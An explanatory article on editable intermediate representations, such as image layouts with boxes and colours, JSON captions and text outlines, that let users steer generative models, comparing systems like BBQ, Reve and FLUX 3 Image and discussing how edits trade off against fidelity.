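# Editable intermediate representations for user control of generative models, and their cost in fidelity

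## What is an editable intermediate representation?

An editable intermediate representation is a structured description that a generative system produces between receiving a request and producing the finished work, and that the user can read and change. An image generator might list the objects it will draw and their positions, a writing system might produce an outline, and a 3D system might produce a short program. The system generates the finished work from this description, so a user who wants something different can edit the description instead of asking again. In *direct generation*, the system goes from request to output with nothing editable in between.

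Suppose someone asks an image generator for a poster of a woman and a dog in a park, with a title across the top. Before drawing anything, the system turns the request into a list with three entries:

| Entry | Box (left, top, right, bottom) | Colour (red, green, blue) | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.12, 0.30, 0.34, 0.92 | 178, 34, 52 | woman in a long red coat, walking |
| Dog | 0.36, 0.64, 0.54, 0.90 | 150, 105, 60 | brown terrier, trotting at the woman's side |
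| Title | 0.20, 0.05, 0.80, 0.16 | 255, 255, 255 | the words "Sunday in the Park" in plain capitals |

The box numbers are fractions of the picture's width and height, measured from the top left corner. A list like this, which gives the position, size and description of each region in an image, is called a *layout*. To move the dog further right, the user drags its box, which changes the left edge from 0.36 to 0.74 and the right edge from 0.54 to 0.92. The rest of the list stays the same, and the system redraws the poster from the edited list.

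The poster example is invented, but working systems come very close to it. In *BBQ-to-Image*, Kachlon, Visheratin and colleagues (2026) generated a scene with a man, a woman and a dog from a file in JSON, a plain-text format for named fields. They then moved the dog by changing its coordinates in the file and generating the image again. Reve's commercial image editor exposes a code-like layout for the same purpose.

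### What happens when the user rewrites the prompt instead

Without the list, the user has to add "with the dog on the far right" to the prompt and try again. This is less precise because of how the pictures are made. Many image generators are *diffusion models*, which start from an array of random noise and remove the noise over a series of steps, guided at each step by the text of the request, until a picture remains. (BBQ uses flow matching, a similar method that also turns noise into an image.) The software computes the starting noise from a number called the *random seed*. The same model, request and seed produce the same picture.

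Under direct generation, the seed, a number that means nothing to a human reader, helps determine the position and number of objects as well as surface texture. Li, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the same kinds of prompt with different seeds and found that the areas where objects tended to appear differed by seed. They then asked for four objects of one kind, 480 times per seed. The best of five seeds gave the right number in 41.0% of images, and the worst in 28.3%.

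A new prompt with a new seed resamples all of these decisions, including the cut of the coat and the lettering of the title as well as the dog's position. Keeping the old seed only partly solves this, because the changed words affect the whole picture. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) was motivated by the same problem, that even the slightest change of wording may produce a completely different image. In *Generating an Image From 1,000 Words*, Gutflaish, Kachlon and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem to short prompts, which leave most of a picture unspecified, so the model fills in the rest arbitrarily. The park prompt, for example, never mentioned a red coat, so the coat can change when the image is regenerated.

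Users can check the decisions in the list before the system renders the picture. This matters most where a picture can be plainly wrong. *When Should Teachers Control AI Generation for Mathematics Visuals?* (2026) uses the example of a word problem about three trays of cupcakes. In a chat tool, the teacher has no access to anything between the prompt and the picture. A second tool first shows a layout, where the teacher can correct quantities, positions, sizes and colours before the tool renders the picture.

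The list also lets a user change one decision without changing the others, and it remains available after the edit. The survey *Agentic Visual Generation* (2026) separates systems that turn a request into a sequence of editing operations from systems that keep a persistent structure of elements or layers. An instruction such as "shift the dog, then brighten the grass" changes the pixels once, whereas a layout persists, so a user who comes back after four more attempts finds the dog's box where they left it. *LICA* (2026), a dataset of graphic designs, stores each design as JSON and renders it in a separate, later step because designers work by repeated revision. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) argue in *RECOMPOSER* that without such a lasting record, users have little help revisiting a decision or changing one while keeping the others. The eight professionals who tried their system reported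 more control than in a chat interface.

The control a user gets depends on what the entries record. Stanford's *Controlling Visual Generative AI Part II* (2026), a course lecture, contrasts writing "dog on the left" with dragging a layer to the desired location. Boxes work well for placing objects, but they would be little use to someone who wanted to make a park feel lonelier.

### Planner and renderer

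A system of this kind has two parts. The *planner* turns the request into the intermediate representation, and the *renderer* turns the representation into the finished output, in any medium. In BBQ, the planner is a vision–language model (a language model that also accepts images) and the renderer is a large image model trained on 25 million images with captions that contain numeric boxes and colours. This division is older than today's image models. Hong, Yang and colleagues (2018) used it in *Inferring Semantic Layout for Hierarchical Text-to-Image Synthesis*. Their planner placed labelled boxes one after another and then sketched an object's outline inside each, and their renderer filled the outlines with pixels. They noted that a user could move objects between the two steps.

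Write $x$ for the request, $z$ for the representation and $y$ for the output. The probability of an output given a request then splits into two factors:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid z, x)$$

The first factor is the planner's probability for each possible layout, given the request. The second is the renderer's probability for each picture, given a layout and perhaps also the request. The sum runs over every layout the planner could produce, and becomes an integral when coordinates are continuous. In practice, every system draws one layout $z$ from the first factor and then one picture $y$ from the second, instead of computing the sum.

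An edit replaces $z$ with $z'$, and the model generates the new picture from $p(y \mid z', x)$ without sampling from the planner again. Rewriting the prompt replaces $x$ with $x'$, which can change everything that depends on $x$, including the layout the user was happy with.

We write $\varepsilon$ for the renderer's noise. Once the seed fixes $\varepsilon$, the picture is a deterministic function of its inputs, $y = g(z, x, \varepsilon)$. If the user keeps $x$ and $\varepsilon$ and changes only $z$, any difference between the two pictures must come from the edit. However, changing the dog's box may also change the light on the grass or slightly alter the woman, and only experiments can show how often this happens.

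Entries can also depend on each other, so changing one sometimes rightly requires changing another. The list describes the dog as "trotting at the woman's side", which stopped being true when the box moved. Kachlon and colleagues give the example of two people hugging, where the hug must be removed if the user pulls their boxes apart. Their planner therefore has a mode that revises an existing JSON file and keeps its fields consistent.

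In a *strict bottleneck*, the renderer receives only the representation (plus noise), not $x$, so the second factor simplifies to $p(y \mid z)$. BBQ's renderer, for example, gets the JSON but neither the short original prompt nor the earlier picture. A *side channel* is any route by which information reaches the output without passing through the editable representation. The renderer of Hong and colleagues had one because it took the text of the request alongside the layout. The teachers' layout tool also has one, since it renders from both the edited layout and the original word problem. If a teacher added a fourth tray to the layout, the renderer would receive one count from the layout and a different one from the word problem.

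Side channels can be useful, because the request may contain details that a layout has no field for, and discarding the request loses them. Feng, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Ranni*, kept the text but weakened its influence by withholding it from the renderer at a rate of 0.7 during training, so that the layout would take priority. When a user edits the layout, Ranni also carries over the old picture's internal data everywhere outside the changed boxes. This second side channel protects the parts of the picture that the user left alone.

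### When does a representation give real control?

People must be able to read and change $z$, and the output must depend on it. The requirement that people can read $z$ excludes most of a neural network's intermediate results, which are long arrays of unlabeled numbers.

A hidden plan fails the second condition. The system draws up a layout and renders from it, but the user cannot change the layout and often never sees it. Li and colleagues observe that most earlier planning systems for images worked this way.

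The third condition is the easiest to overlook because a decorative plan looks the same as a working one. In the notation above, a plan is decorative if $p(y \mid z', x)$ equals $p(y \mid z, x)$ whatever the user writes in $z'$. Li and colleagues' interface deliberately allows this for individual elements of the plan. Each element has an influence dial, and an element set to "None" stays on the screen but has no effect on the image. Users can see this from the label, but in interfaces without one, they can find out only by trying an edit.

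Dependence on $z$ also varies in degree, as a test by Kachlon and colleagues illustrates. They gave several image models the coordinates of boxes to fill, ran an object detector on the results, and scored how well the detected objects matched the boxes. On real photographs the detector scored 50.2, which is the practical ceiling. BBQ scored 28.6, and InstanceDiffusion, a model built specifically for boxes, scored 38.8. Two strong general-purpose models of the time, Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.2 Pro, scored 5 and 3.5. Anyone can read and edit the coordinates in a prompt for those two models, but the coordinates have almost no effect on where objects appear.

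### Four things called fidelity

People who ask how much an editable representation reduces fidelity may mean any of four things, and an answer about one can be wrong about another.

*Edit adherence* is how closely the new output follows the user's change. On the park poster, it is whether the dog now fills its new box. *Preservation* is how far everything the user did not edit, such as the woman, the title and the trees, stays the same. Either is easy to achieve alone. A system could preserve everything by returning the old poster untouched, or follow the edit by drawing a different park and a different woman with the dog in the right spot. *Learning What and Where to Draw* (2016), an early experiment with boxes, reports an example of both. When the text and noise stayed fixed, a bird followed its box around the picture, and the background was usually similar but not perfectly constant.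 The bird also kept facing the same way, apparently because the noise, not the box, controlled its direction.

*Reconstruction fidelity* is how closely an existing work can be recovered from its representation alone. Gutflaish and colleagues measure it with a procedure they call text-as-a-bottleneck reconstruction. A captioning model describes a real image, the generator draws a new image using only that description, and human raters choose which of two models' attempts looks more like the original. A poor score may come from the captioning model or the generator as well as from the format of the description.

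*Output quality* is how good the result is, as judged by people or measured by automatic metrics, regardless of whether it follows the edit. A model can far outperform a rival on reconstruction fidelity without having better output quality. FIBO, which Gutflaish and colleagues trained on long structured captions, beat the rival model HiDream in 88.9% of reconstruction comparisons and lost 4.5%. When raters chose which model's images they preferred, using images generated from a separate set of 150 captions, FIBO won 42.3% of comparisons and HiDream won 43.5%.

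The usual automatic measure of output quality for images is the *Fréchet inception distance*, or FID. It passes a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones through Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, and compares the statistics of the features that come out. With means $\mu_r, \mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r, \Sigma_g$ for the real and generated sets,

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

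A lower FID is better in principle. But *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that held-out real photographs from ImageNet score 1.68 against the collection's training images, while many recent generators score around 1.5 or below, even though people can still easily tell their pictures from real ones. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (Lee and Pak, 2026) adds that the choice of reference images matters, because with a widely scattered set, FID can get worse as the samples get better. Small differences in FID between an editable system and a direct one therefore mean little. FID also compares whole collections and doesn't measure whether one particular dog moved, so a renderer that ignored the layout entirely could still score very well.

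## How does an image generator with an editable layout work?

The oldest systems of this kind started from a *scene graph*, a diagram that lists the objects in a picture and joins them with labelled relations, such as "dog beside woman" or "dog on grass". In sg2im, a system from 2018, one network turned the graph into boxes and rough outlines, and another turned those into pixels. A user could change "beside" to "behind" and get a different picture. But a scene graph doesn't include distances, so the user couldn't ask for the dog to be three steps behind the woman. Other models took boxes directly. Kachlon and colleagues note that these models usually worked with a limited vocabulary of objects.

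By 2022, text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion could draw almost anything a caption might mention, but they had no input for a box. GLIGEN and ControlNet, both from 2023, added spatial inputs to an existing generator without retraining it from scratch. GLIGEN keeps the generator's original weights fixed and inserts new layers between the old ones. Each box enters as a vector $b_i$ that combines its coordinates with a phrase such as "brown terrier", and the new layers mix these vectors into the picture's internal features $h$:

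$$h' = h + \tanh(\gamma)\, A(h, b_1, \dots, b_n)$$

Here $A$ is an attention operation that lets each part of the picture take in information from the boxes that concern it. The learned number $\gamma$ starts at zero, so the generator at first behaves exactly as it did before, and the boxes gain influence during training. ControlNet attaches a trainable copy of part of the generator through connections that also start at zero. Instead of a list, it takes an image such as an edge map, a depth map or a stick figure in the desired pose. A third group of methods, including BoxDiff, needs no training and steers objects towards their boxes while the generator removes the noise.

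Newer systems mostly take boxes through the generator's ordinary text input. Developers write box coordinates into the training captions, and the network learns what they mean the same way it learns what "terrier" means. Black Forest Labs, for example, released FLUX.1 Tools in November 2024 as a separate suite of models for adding control to its base generator, but its current generator, FLUX 3 Image, accepts boxes itself. ControlNet's inputs are harder to express in text, because a box's four coordinates can't record a pose or the line of a shoulder.

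### Training BBQ's renderer

BBQ, which the company BRIA published in February 2026, shows in detail how captions can replace special layers. Its renderer began as FIBO, BRIA's earlier model of about eight billion parameters. An ordinary training caption for the park poster might be "a woman walking her dog in a park", but FIBO's captions are long JSON files, which a vision-language model writes from the training images. They describe each object's attributes, the spatial relations between objects, and the photographic style. Each attribute has its own field, so a user can change the lighting field and get new lighting while the rest of the scene stays mostly intact. BRIA's researchers call this property native disentanglement.

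FIBO's values were still words. A caption could put the dog at the "bottom centre" and call it "brown", which leaves much open to interpretation. Kachlon and colleagues kept the format but replaced the words for place and colour with measurements. They found general-purpose models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 too unreliable for this, so they used a specialised program for each quantity. Grounded SAM2, which finds objects from a text description, supplied a box for every object in the caption. Depth Anything V2 estimated each object's relative distance from the viewer. Pylette extracted each object's dominant colours as RGB triplets (amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255), along with a palette for the whole picture.

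Pylette reads colours from the pixels, so the triplet for a red coat in shadow is a dark red, though the cloth itself may be brighter. A designer who enters a brand's exact red for a scene at dusk is therefore asking for a coat that looks that red in poor light, rather than cloth of that red.

The team then continued training FIBO on 25 million images with the new captions. They ran 80,000 steps with 512 images in each, which comes to about 41 million viewings, or fewer than two per image. The training method, flow matching, mixes each picture $y$ with noise $\varepsilon$ in a proportion $t$ between 0 and 1. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture and the caption $z$, and has to predict the direction that leads from the picture to the noise:

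$$y_t = (1-t)\,y + t\,\varepsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left\lVert v_\theta(y_t, t, z) - (\varepsilon - y) \right\rVert^2$$

To generate a picture, the software starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction backwards in small steps.

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ contains no term for boxes or colours, and the team added no layers or special tokens for them. The network still learns to use the numbers during training because they lower its prediction error. When $t$ is close to 1, the mixture is almost all noise, and the digits "0.36, 0.64, 0.54, 0.90" are the best available evidence of where the dog is. This keeps the architecture simple, but someone has to measure the objects in 25 million images before training.

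The team then trained the model in two shorter rounds. They first fine-tuned it on 3,000 hand-picked images to make its pictures look better. In the second round, they used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs where one is better than the other, to improve the lettering.

### From a short prompt to JSON and back

Few people would want to write a long JSON file with exact coordinates and RGB values by hand, so BBQ has a planner to do it. The planner is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL, an open vision–language model from Alibaba, with four billion parameters. It has three modes:

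- *Generate* expands a short prompt into a complete JSON file, including boxes and colours.
- *Refine* takes an existing file and a written instruction, such as "move the dog to the right", and returns a revised file.
- *Inspire* takes a picture and writes a file that describes it, which the user can then edit or use as a template.

Kachlon and colleagues trained the planner on synthetic prompts and editing instructions. They report that Gemini 2.5 also works well as a planner, although it had been too imprecise to label the training images. Labeling requires more accuracy because a misplaced box in a training caption weakens the link between numbers and pixels that the renderer is supposed to learn. When planning a new scene, the model can put the dog in any plausible spot, since there is no photograph to match.

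These invented entries describe the dog from the park poster before and after the user moves it. The field names are simplified, but the numbers follow BBQ's conventions.

Before:

```json
{
  "description": "brown terrier, trotting",
  "relationship": "at the woman's side",
  "box": [0.36, 0.64, 0.54, 0.90],
  "color": [150, 105, 60]
}
```

After:

```json
{
  "description": "brown terrier, trotting",
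  "relationship": "alone, several steps from the woman",
  "box": [0.74, 0.64, 0.92, 0.90],
  "color": [150, 105, 60]
}
```

Dragging the dog changes only the "box" line, so the Refine mode has to correct the "relationship" line, as well as the woman's entry if it mentions a dog at her side. A model may therefore rewrite fields the user never touched, but these changes are easy to check because ordinary software can list every line that differs between two text files. The renderer then redraws the poster from the revised file, usually with the same random seed.

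### How accurately does BBQ follow the numbers?

Kachlon and colleagues tested the boxes using InstanceDiffusion's procedure. They took object labels and boxes from COCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday scenes, and used the detector YOLOv8 to check where the generated objects appeared.

The comparison rests on *intersection over union*, the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

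$$\mathrm{IoU}(B, B') = \frac{|B \cap B'|}{|B \cup B'|}$$

The IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. The dog's box on the poster takes up 0.18 of the picture's width. If a generator draws the dog at the right size but a third of its width too far to the right, the two boxes share a strip 0.12 wide and together span 0.24, so the IoU is 0.5.

*Average precision*, or AP, turns these overlaps into a score. For a threshold $\tau$, a detection counts as correct if it has the right label and an IoU of at least $\tau$ with a requested box that no other detection has already claimed. The scoring program ranks the detections from most to least confident and works down the list. At each point it records *precision*, the share of detections so far that are correct, and *recall*, the share of requested boxes found so far. AP at that threshold is the area under the curve of precision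 $p_\tau$ against recall $r$. COCO's main score averages this over ten thresholds, and also over all the categories of object:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{\tau \in \{0.50,\, 0.55,\, \dots,\, 0.95\}} \int_0^1 p_\tau(r)\, dr$$

At the loosest threshold, the dog may be off by a third of its width. At the strictest, it may be off by about half a per cent of the picture's width, or five pixels in an image 1,024 pixels wide. The table gives AP as a percentage, and AP50, which uses only the loosest threshold. The last column is for LVIS, a collection with more than a thousand object categories, for which the researchers used a different detector.

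| Source of the pictures | COCO AP | COCO AP50 | LVIS AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 50.2 | 66.7 | 44.6 |
| InstanceDiffusion | 38.8 | 55.4 | 17.9 |
| BBQ | 28.6 | 40.9 | 13.1 |
| GLIGEN | 19.6 | 35.0 | 9.9 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 5 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| FLUX.2 Pro (Black Forest Labs) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 2.1 |

On COCO, BBQ reaches 57% of the score that real photographs get, and InstanceDiffusion reaches 77%. Numbers in a caption therefore give real control over position, but layers built for that purpose give more.

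BBQ's lead over GLIGEN is weaker evidence about the two methods, because BBQ is also a much larger, newer model with far more training. InstanceDiffusion is also much smaller than BBQ but still beats it, which suggests that special layers help. Kachlon and colleagues reply that InstanceDiffusion is less suited to repeated edits because it lacks BBQ's native disentanglement. They support this with example pictures of BBQ's edits, without a measurement that compares the two models. The two general-purpose models may follow phrases like "on the far right" much better than they follow coordinates. Black Forest Labs has since replaced FLUX.2.

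The LVIS scores also vary widely with object size. BBQ scores 37.4 on large objects, 13.9 on medium ones and 1.6 on small ones, which the benchmark defines as covering less area than a square of 32 by 32 pixels. InstanceDiffusion scores only 5.5 on small objects. Real photographs score 33.2, so the detector can find many small objects when they are present. Someone laying out a poster can expect a person or a dog to land roughly in its box, but can't expect the same of a cup on a distant table.

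To test colour, the researchers generated 200 pictures of single objects on a white background, each with a target RGB value. They cut out the object, grouped its pixels into five clusters of similar colour, dropped any cluster with less than 5% of the pixels, and compared the target with the closest remaining cluster. This test is lenient because an object with patches of several colours can score well if one patch is right. They compared colours in CIELab, a colour space with one axis for lightness and two, $a$ and $b$, for hue and saturation. They used two measures, and lower is better for both. The first is the straight-line distance in the $a$–$b$ plane, which ignores lightness. The second, CIEDE2000 or $\Delta E_{00}$, estimates how different two colours look overall, and a difference of about 1 is close to the smallest that people notice.

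| Model | Mean $a$–$b$ distance | 90th percentile of $a$–$b$ distance | Mean $\Delta E_{00}$ | Median $\Delta E_{00}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 7.16 | 13.30 | 5.93 | 5.76 |
| FLUX.2 Pro | 10.07 | 19.30 | 6.64 | 6.12 |
| FIBO | 10.32 | 20.36 | 6.74 | 7.32 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 10.91 | 20.80 | 6.50 | 5.72 |

BBQ gets hue and saturation closest on average, and its largest errors are much smaller than its rivals'. Its lead in overall color difference ($\Delta E_{00}$) is slight. Nano Banana Pro has a marginally better median, and when Kachlon and colleagues repeated the analysis with eight clusters, FLUX.2 Pro had the best mean, at 5.67 against BBQ's 5.74. They attribute this to lighting, because $\Delta E_{00}$ counts shading as error and, they say, some rivals light objects more evenly.

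FIBO's row is the most informative for designing a representation, because FIBO received only the colour name that a vision–language model judged closest to the target, yet its mean $\Delta E_{00}$ was only 0.8 worse than BBQ's. Giving the colour as a number instead of a name therefore improves accuracy much less than one might expect. It also doesn't give the "deterministic" precision that the paper promises, because an average error of almost 6 is plainly visible. A company that needs its logo in an exact shade would still have to correct the colour afterwards.

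### Reve's nested layouts

Reve's commercial editor uses a richer layout. In the version Reve (2026) introduced in June, regions can contain other regions, and each can have optional details such as a colour or a reference image. On the park poster, the woman's region might contain a region for her coat, which might in turn contain one for its buttons. The company compares this to HTML, which describes a web page as elements inside other elements, and to SVG, which describes a drawing as shapes. Moving a group of shapes in SVG moves everything inside it, but the company does not specify whether dragging the woman's region would likewise move her coat and its buttons.

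Reve calls the system that produces and renders these layouts a Large Layout Model. It accepts any combination of layouts, written instructions and images, so a user can start with a sentence, a finished layout, or an existing picture and a request to change it. The model first generates a *thinking trace*, the working text that a reasoning model writes before it answers, then derives the layout from this trace and renders the pixels. Reve built the model from Alibaba's open Qwen language models, which it trained further to reason about space. The training data came from billions of images, and Reve began the labelling process with detailed human annotations.

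A language model is a sensible choice for this kind of planning because it can resolve questions in words before placing anything. One of Reve's published demonstrations of version 2.1 uses a prompt for 15 baby emperor penguins in a line. A planner can write down 15 regions, and the user can count them before the renderer starts.

Users can change a Reve picture by typing an instruction or by editing the layout directly. In either case, the renderer can use the old picture as a reference, which helps carry over details that the layout never recorded, or it can draw the new version from the layout alone. Using the layout alone prevents flaws from accumulating over repeated edits, but the layout then has to describe whatever the user wants to keep. This is one reason the number of regions matters. In Reve's tests, pictures drawn from layouts came closer to the originals as the number of regions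 increased from zero to 50.

The thinking trace could be another side channel. If the renderer receives the trace along with the layout, the trace may still place the dog beside the woman after the user has moved the dog's box. Reve doesn't say whether its renderer works from the layout alone, as BBQ's does. In its two accounts of the model, Reve gives no box-alignment score to compare with BBQ's 28.6, but it does report that layout models made better pictures than prompt-based models of the same size.

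### FLUX 3 Image and Canva Craft

Users of FLUX 3 Image also work with boxes, but they have to supply them. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image* describes two uses, composing a new picture from boxes and editing a finished picture one box at a time. Runware, which resells access to image models, documents the format. The prompt contains a JSON table that gives each element an identifier and a box. Coordinates run from 0 to 1000 in the order top, left, bottom, right. The poster's dog would be [640, 360, 900, 540] before the move and [640, 740, 900, 920] after it. BBQ uses fractions and puts the left edge first, so a user who moves a layout between the two systems has to reorder and rescale every box.

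Runware's example starts from a photograph of a mountain and adds three things to it:

| Element | Box (top, left, bottom, right) |
|---|---|
| Hiker | 90, 125, 745, 405 |
| Golden retriever | 245, 375, 775, 560 |
| Water bottle | 540, 560, 830, 630 |

The rest of the prompt is ordinary prose that describes the hiker's rust-red jacket and the dog's harness, gives the order from left to right, and specifies light and shadows that match the photograph. The hiker's and dog's boxes overlap slightly, as they should when the dog is sitting right beside the hiker.

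These boxes are part of the request. Neither company describes a step in which FLUX 3 Image proposes a layout for the user to correct, so it appears to have a renderer that responds to boxes but no planner. Black Forest Labs offers a connection through which AI assistants can call the model, and an assistant that drew up the table and showed it to the user before sending it would be acting as the planner. Without such an assistant, FLUX 3 Image users don't get the complete draft layout that BBQ and Reve give their users.

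When FLUX 3 Image edits an existing picture, the renderer works from the picture as well as the boxes. Black Forest Labs promises that everything the user didn't touch will stay exactly where it was. Following this literally would sometimes be a mistake, because an object can affect the picture outside its box. A dog in low sun, for example, casts a shadow well beyond its own box, and the grass there has to darken for the dog to look like it's standing on it. Runware's request for matching shadows requires this kind of change.

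Craft, the first image model from the online design company Canva, plans a layout before it generates an image. It became available worldwide in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Canva Launches Craft Image Model That Plans Layouts Before Rendering* (2026), the planning stage sets the visual relationships within the composition and decides where the text will go. Canva trained the model on millions of templates that people had made for its design library, such as posters, menus and presentations, instead of on photographs. Templates suit a planner for graphic design, where much depends on the placement of text.

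It is still unclear whether users can edit Craft's plan, but the available evidence suggests that it is hidden from them. EconoTimes mentions no way to see or change the plan, either in Dream Lab, the part of Canva where people use Craft, or through the developer interface. Canva says the model's design allows more targeted changes to single elements and that more advanced editing features are coming. Those features could give users access to the plan or better tools for editing finished images.

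Craft's users can convert the finished image into editable elements with a separate Canva tool, Magic Layers. This may work as well as an editable plan for moving a headline, but probably not for moving the dog, because the elements come from pixels that already exist. If a user drags the dog across the park, it keeps the lighting from its old position, and the grass it used to cover has to be filled in. With an editable plan, the renderer would redraw both the dog and the grass for the new arrangement.

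## How do editable outlines and plans steer text and code?

A writer planning an article has to decide which points to make and in what order, so an outline records content and sequence instead of the positions that boxes mark in an image layout. Researchers separated these decisions from the choice of words long before image generators had layouts.

### From content plans to question blueprints

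Early text generators had what amounted to a planner and a renderer. Kathleen McKeown's TEXT, from the 1980s, answered questions about a naval database. It first picked a schema, a fixed pattern such as "identify the thing, describe its attributes, give an example", and filled it with facts. A second component turned the facts into English sentences. Neural networks that generate text directly later replaced most of these pipelines.

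Plans soon returned to story writing with Plan-and-Write (Yao and colleagues, 2019), which chose one keyword for each sentence of a five-sentence story, then wrote the story from those keywords. Changing a keyword could change the story, but a single keyword determines little of the sentence.

Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, planned summaries as a list of questions with short answers, which they called a blueprint. For a summary about the Shelby Mustang, a sports car, one entry was "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970?" with the answer "Ford". No dataset contained blueprints, so they created them from finished summaries. A question-writing model produced far too many pairs, and filters removed those with wrong answers or repeated content. In the Mustang example, the filters kept four of 18 pairs.

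Narayan and colleagues' main model reads the source documents, writes a blueprint and then writes the summary. To apply an edit, the software swaps in the revised blueprint and the model continues from there. The model still has access to the documents as well as the blueprint, because the researchers doubted that a blueprint could hold everything a summary needs.

One of their examples is an answer about Old English Bulldogs. The model's blueprint had a garbled question about whether the breed was extinct and another about other extinct breeds. A user corrected the first question and replaced the second with one about what people bred the dogs for. The new answer correctly stated that the breed is extinct and continued, "It was bred for fighting in public arenas." The model added the pronoun "It" to connect the sentences, although the blueprint didn't specify it.

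They also tested one kind of edit at scale by automatically deleting every question the documents couldn't answer. On a collection of Wikipedia introductions, the share of summary sentences that the sources supported rose from 60.6% to 64.4%, according to an automatic check. The score for word overlap with human-written summaries fell from 39.8 to 37.4.

The text followed short blueprints more closely than long ones. Human annotators found that the main model left out 2.0% of the planned questions in the Wikipedia introductions, but 26.6% in summaries of television episodes, where a typical blueprint has 28 questions. A long blueprint also used up much of the model's output limit, leaving less room for the summary. A second model, which planned and wrote one sentence at a time, left out 12.0% for the television episodes. But it never produces a full blueprint that a user could rearrange before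 the writing starts, and annotators judged 81.7% of its questions on those episodes redundant.

Huot, Maynez and colleagues (2023), in *Text-Blueprint*, turned the method into a web demonstration where users could remove questions or type their own. People who add a question usually don't know the answer, so they trained a new version on questions alone. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) also dropped the answers, for texts that cite their sources. In one demonstration, for the query "Why is the sky blue?", the first answer in the blueprint was wrong. The wrong answer appeared in the documents, so the automatic filter would probably have missed it, but a reader could remove it. Huot and colleagues left measuring the effect of such human edits to future work.

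A plan can also describe a change instead of the finished text. In *PEER*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a model on Wikipedia's edit history, using editors' comments as stand-ins for plans. The user or the model writes a plan such as "use simpler language", and the model revises the text to match. Each plan covers only one revision, so it doesn't persist the way a layout does.

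These systems needed special training for one plan format. Today's general-purpose language models can write an outline in almost any format and then work from the user's edited copy, because the outline is ordinary text in the prompt. A thinking trace may also contain a plan, but users normally can't edit it before the model answers, and it may or may not influence the answer.

### Editing a four-point outline

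Suppose the people behind the "Sunday in the Park" poster also want an article arguing that the council should close the park road to cars on Sundays. A model proposes four points and drafts a sentence for each:

| Point | First draft |
|---|---|
| 1. Traffic | A count in May found only 40 cars an hour on the park road on Sundays. |
| 2. Trial | Last summer the council closed the road for six Sundays, and the number of visitors doubled. |
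| 3. Cost | Closing it every week would be cheap, because the council still has the barriers from the trial. |
| 4. Neighbours | Even at that price, some neighbours object because they fear diverted traffic, but nobody reported a jam on those six Sundays. |

The user deletes point 2 and swaps points 3 and 4. If the software only deleted and moved the matching sentences, the article would no longer make sense. "Even at that price" would come before any mention of a price, and "those six Sundays" and "the trial" would refer to things the article never introduced. A competent model can fix these problems by rewording, for example by writing that the council already owns the barriers.

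The reply to the neighbours is harder to repair, because its only evidence was the trial. The model could leave the objection unanswered, or drop it even though the user kept that point. It could also write a new reply, such as that the nearby streets can easily absorb 40 cars an hour. That reply would read well and use the count from point 1, but the user never approved it, and nobody has checked whether the streets have room.

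The right repair also depends on why the user deleted the trial, and the outline has no field for the reason. The article can still mention that a trial took place if only the visitor figure was wrong, but not if the trial is confidential. A model that still has the first draft or the user's notes in its context may also bring the trial back, because both are side channels.

For text, then, preservation means that the unedited paragraphs keep whatever facts still hold, even if some of their wording has to change.

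### How much freedom should the writer have?

Making the model stick closely to the plan's wording can limit unwanted changes. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) compared stricter and looser ways of turning planned reasoning steps into a finished argument for banning single-use plastics.

Their system builds an argument from three steps. For each step, a controller picks a subtopic, such as the success of existing bans, and a rhetorical structure, such as giving an example. The language model receives the subtopic as a written hint. To enforce the structure, the system writes the opening words of the step itself, such as "For example", and the model has to continue from them. The model then combines the steps under one of three instructions:

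- *Strict*: copy the steps almost word for word and in order, adding only short transitions, an introduction or a conclusion.
- *Faithful*: keep every step and the order, but rephrase lightly.
- *Restructured*: keep the ideas, but reword and reorganise freely.

Bamberger and colleagues generated 1,000 arguments in each mode. GPT-5-mini judged each argument by answering 13 yes-or-no questions, six about the steps and seven about the finished text. The table gives the percentage of checks passed.

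| Check | Strict | Faithful | Restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps have the planned structure | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Steps cover the planned subtopic | 87.8 | 74.4 | 86.4 |
| Finished text has the planned structures | 96.2 | 67.1 | 63.4 |
| Finished text covers the planned subtopics | 93.5 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Finished text keeps the planned order | 87.9 | 64.7 | 80.0 |
| All 13 checks | 93.8 | 81.4 | 86.2 |

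Strict writing followed the plan best. Faithful writing scored almost five points below restructured writing, although it should have come second. It also kept the plan's order less often than restructured writing did, even though only the restructured instructions allowed the model to change that order.

Much of this gap arose before the model started on the final text. The prompt already included the mode's instruction when the model wrote the steps, and in faithful mode those steps strayed from their subtopics much more often. The step subtopics alone account for more than half of the overall difference between faithful and restructured writing. Because the steps differed across the three modes, the experiment is weak evidence that light rephrasing is worse than free rewriting. Bamberger and colleagues conclude that the distinction between the two modes needs more investigation.

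The difference between subtopics and structures is clearer, since both looser modes kept around 90% or more of the subtopics but lost about a third of the structures. If a user lets the model rephrase, the point "recycling systems are failing" will probably survive, but the instruction "open this paragraph with an example" may not.

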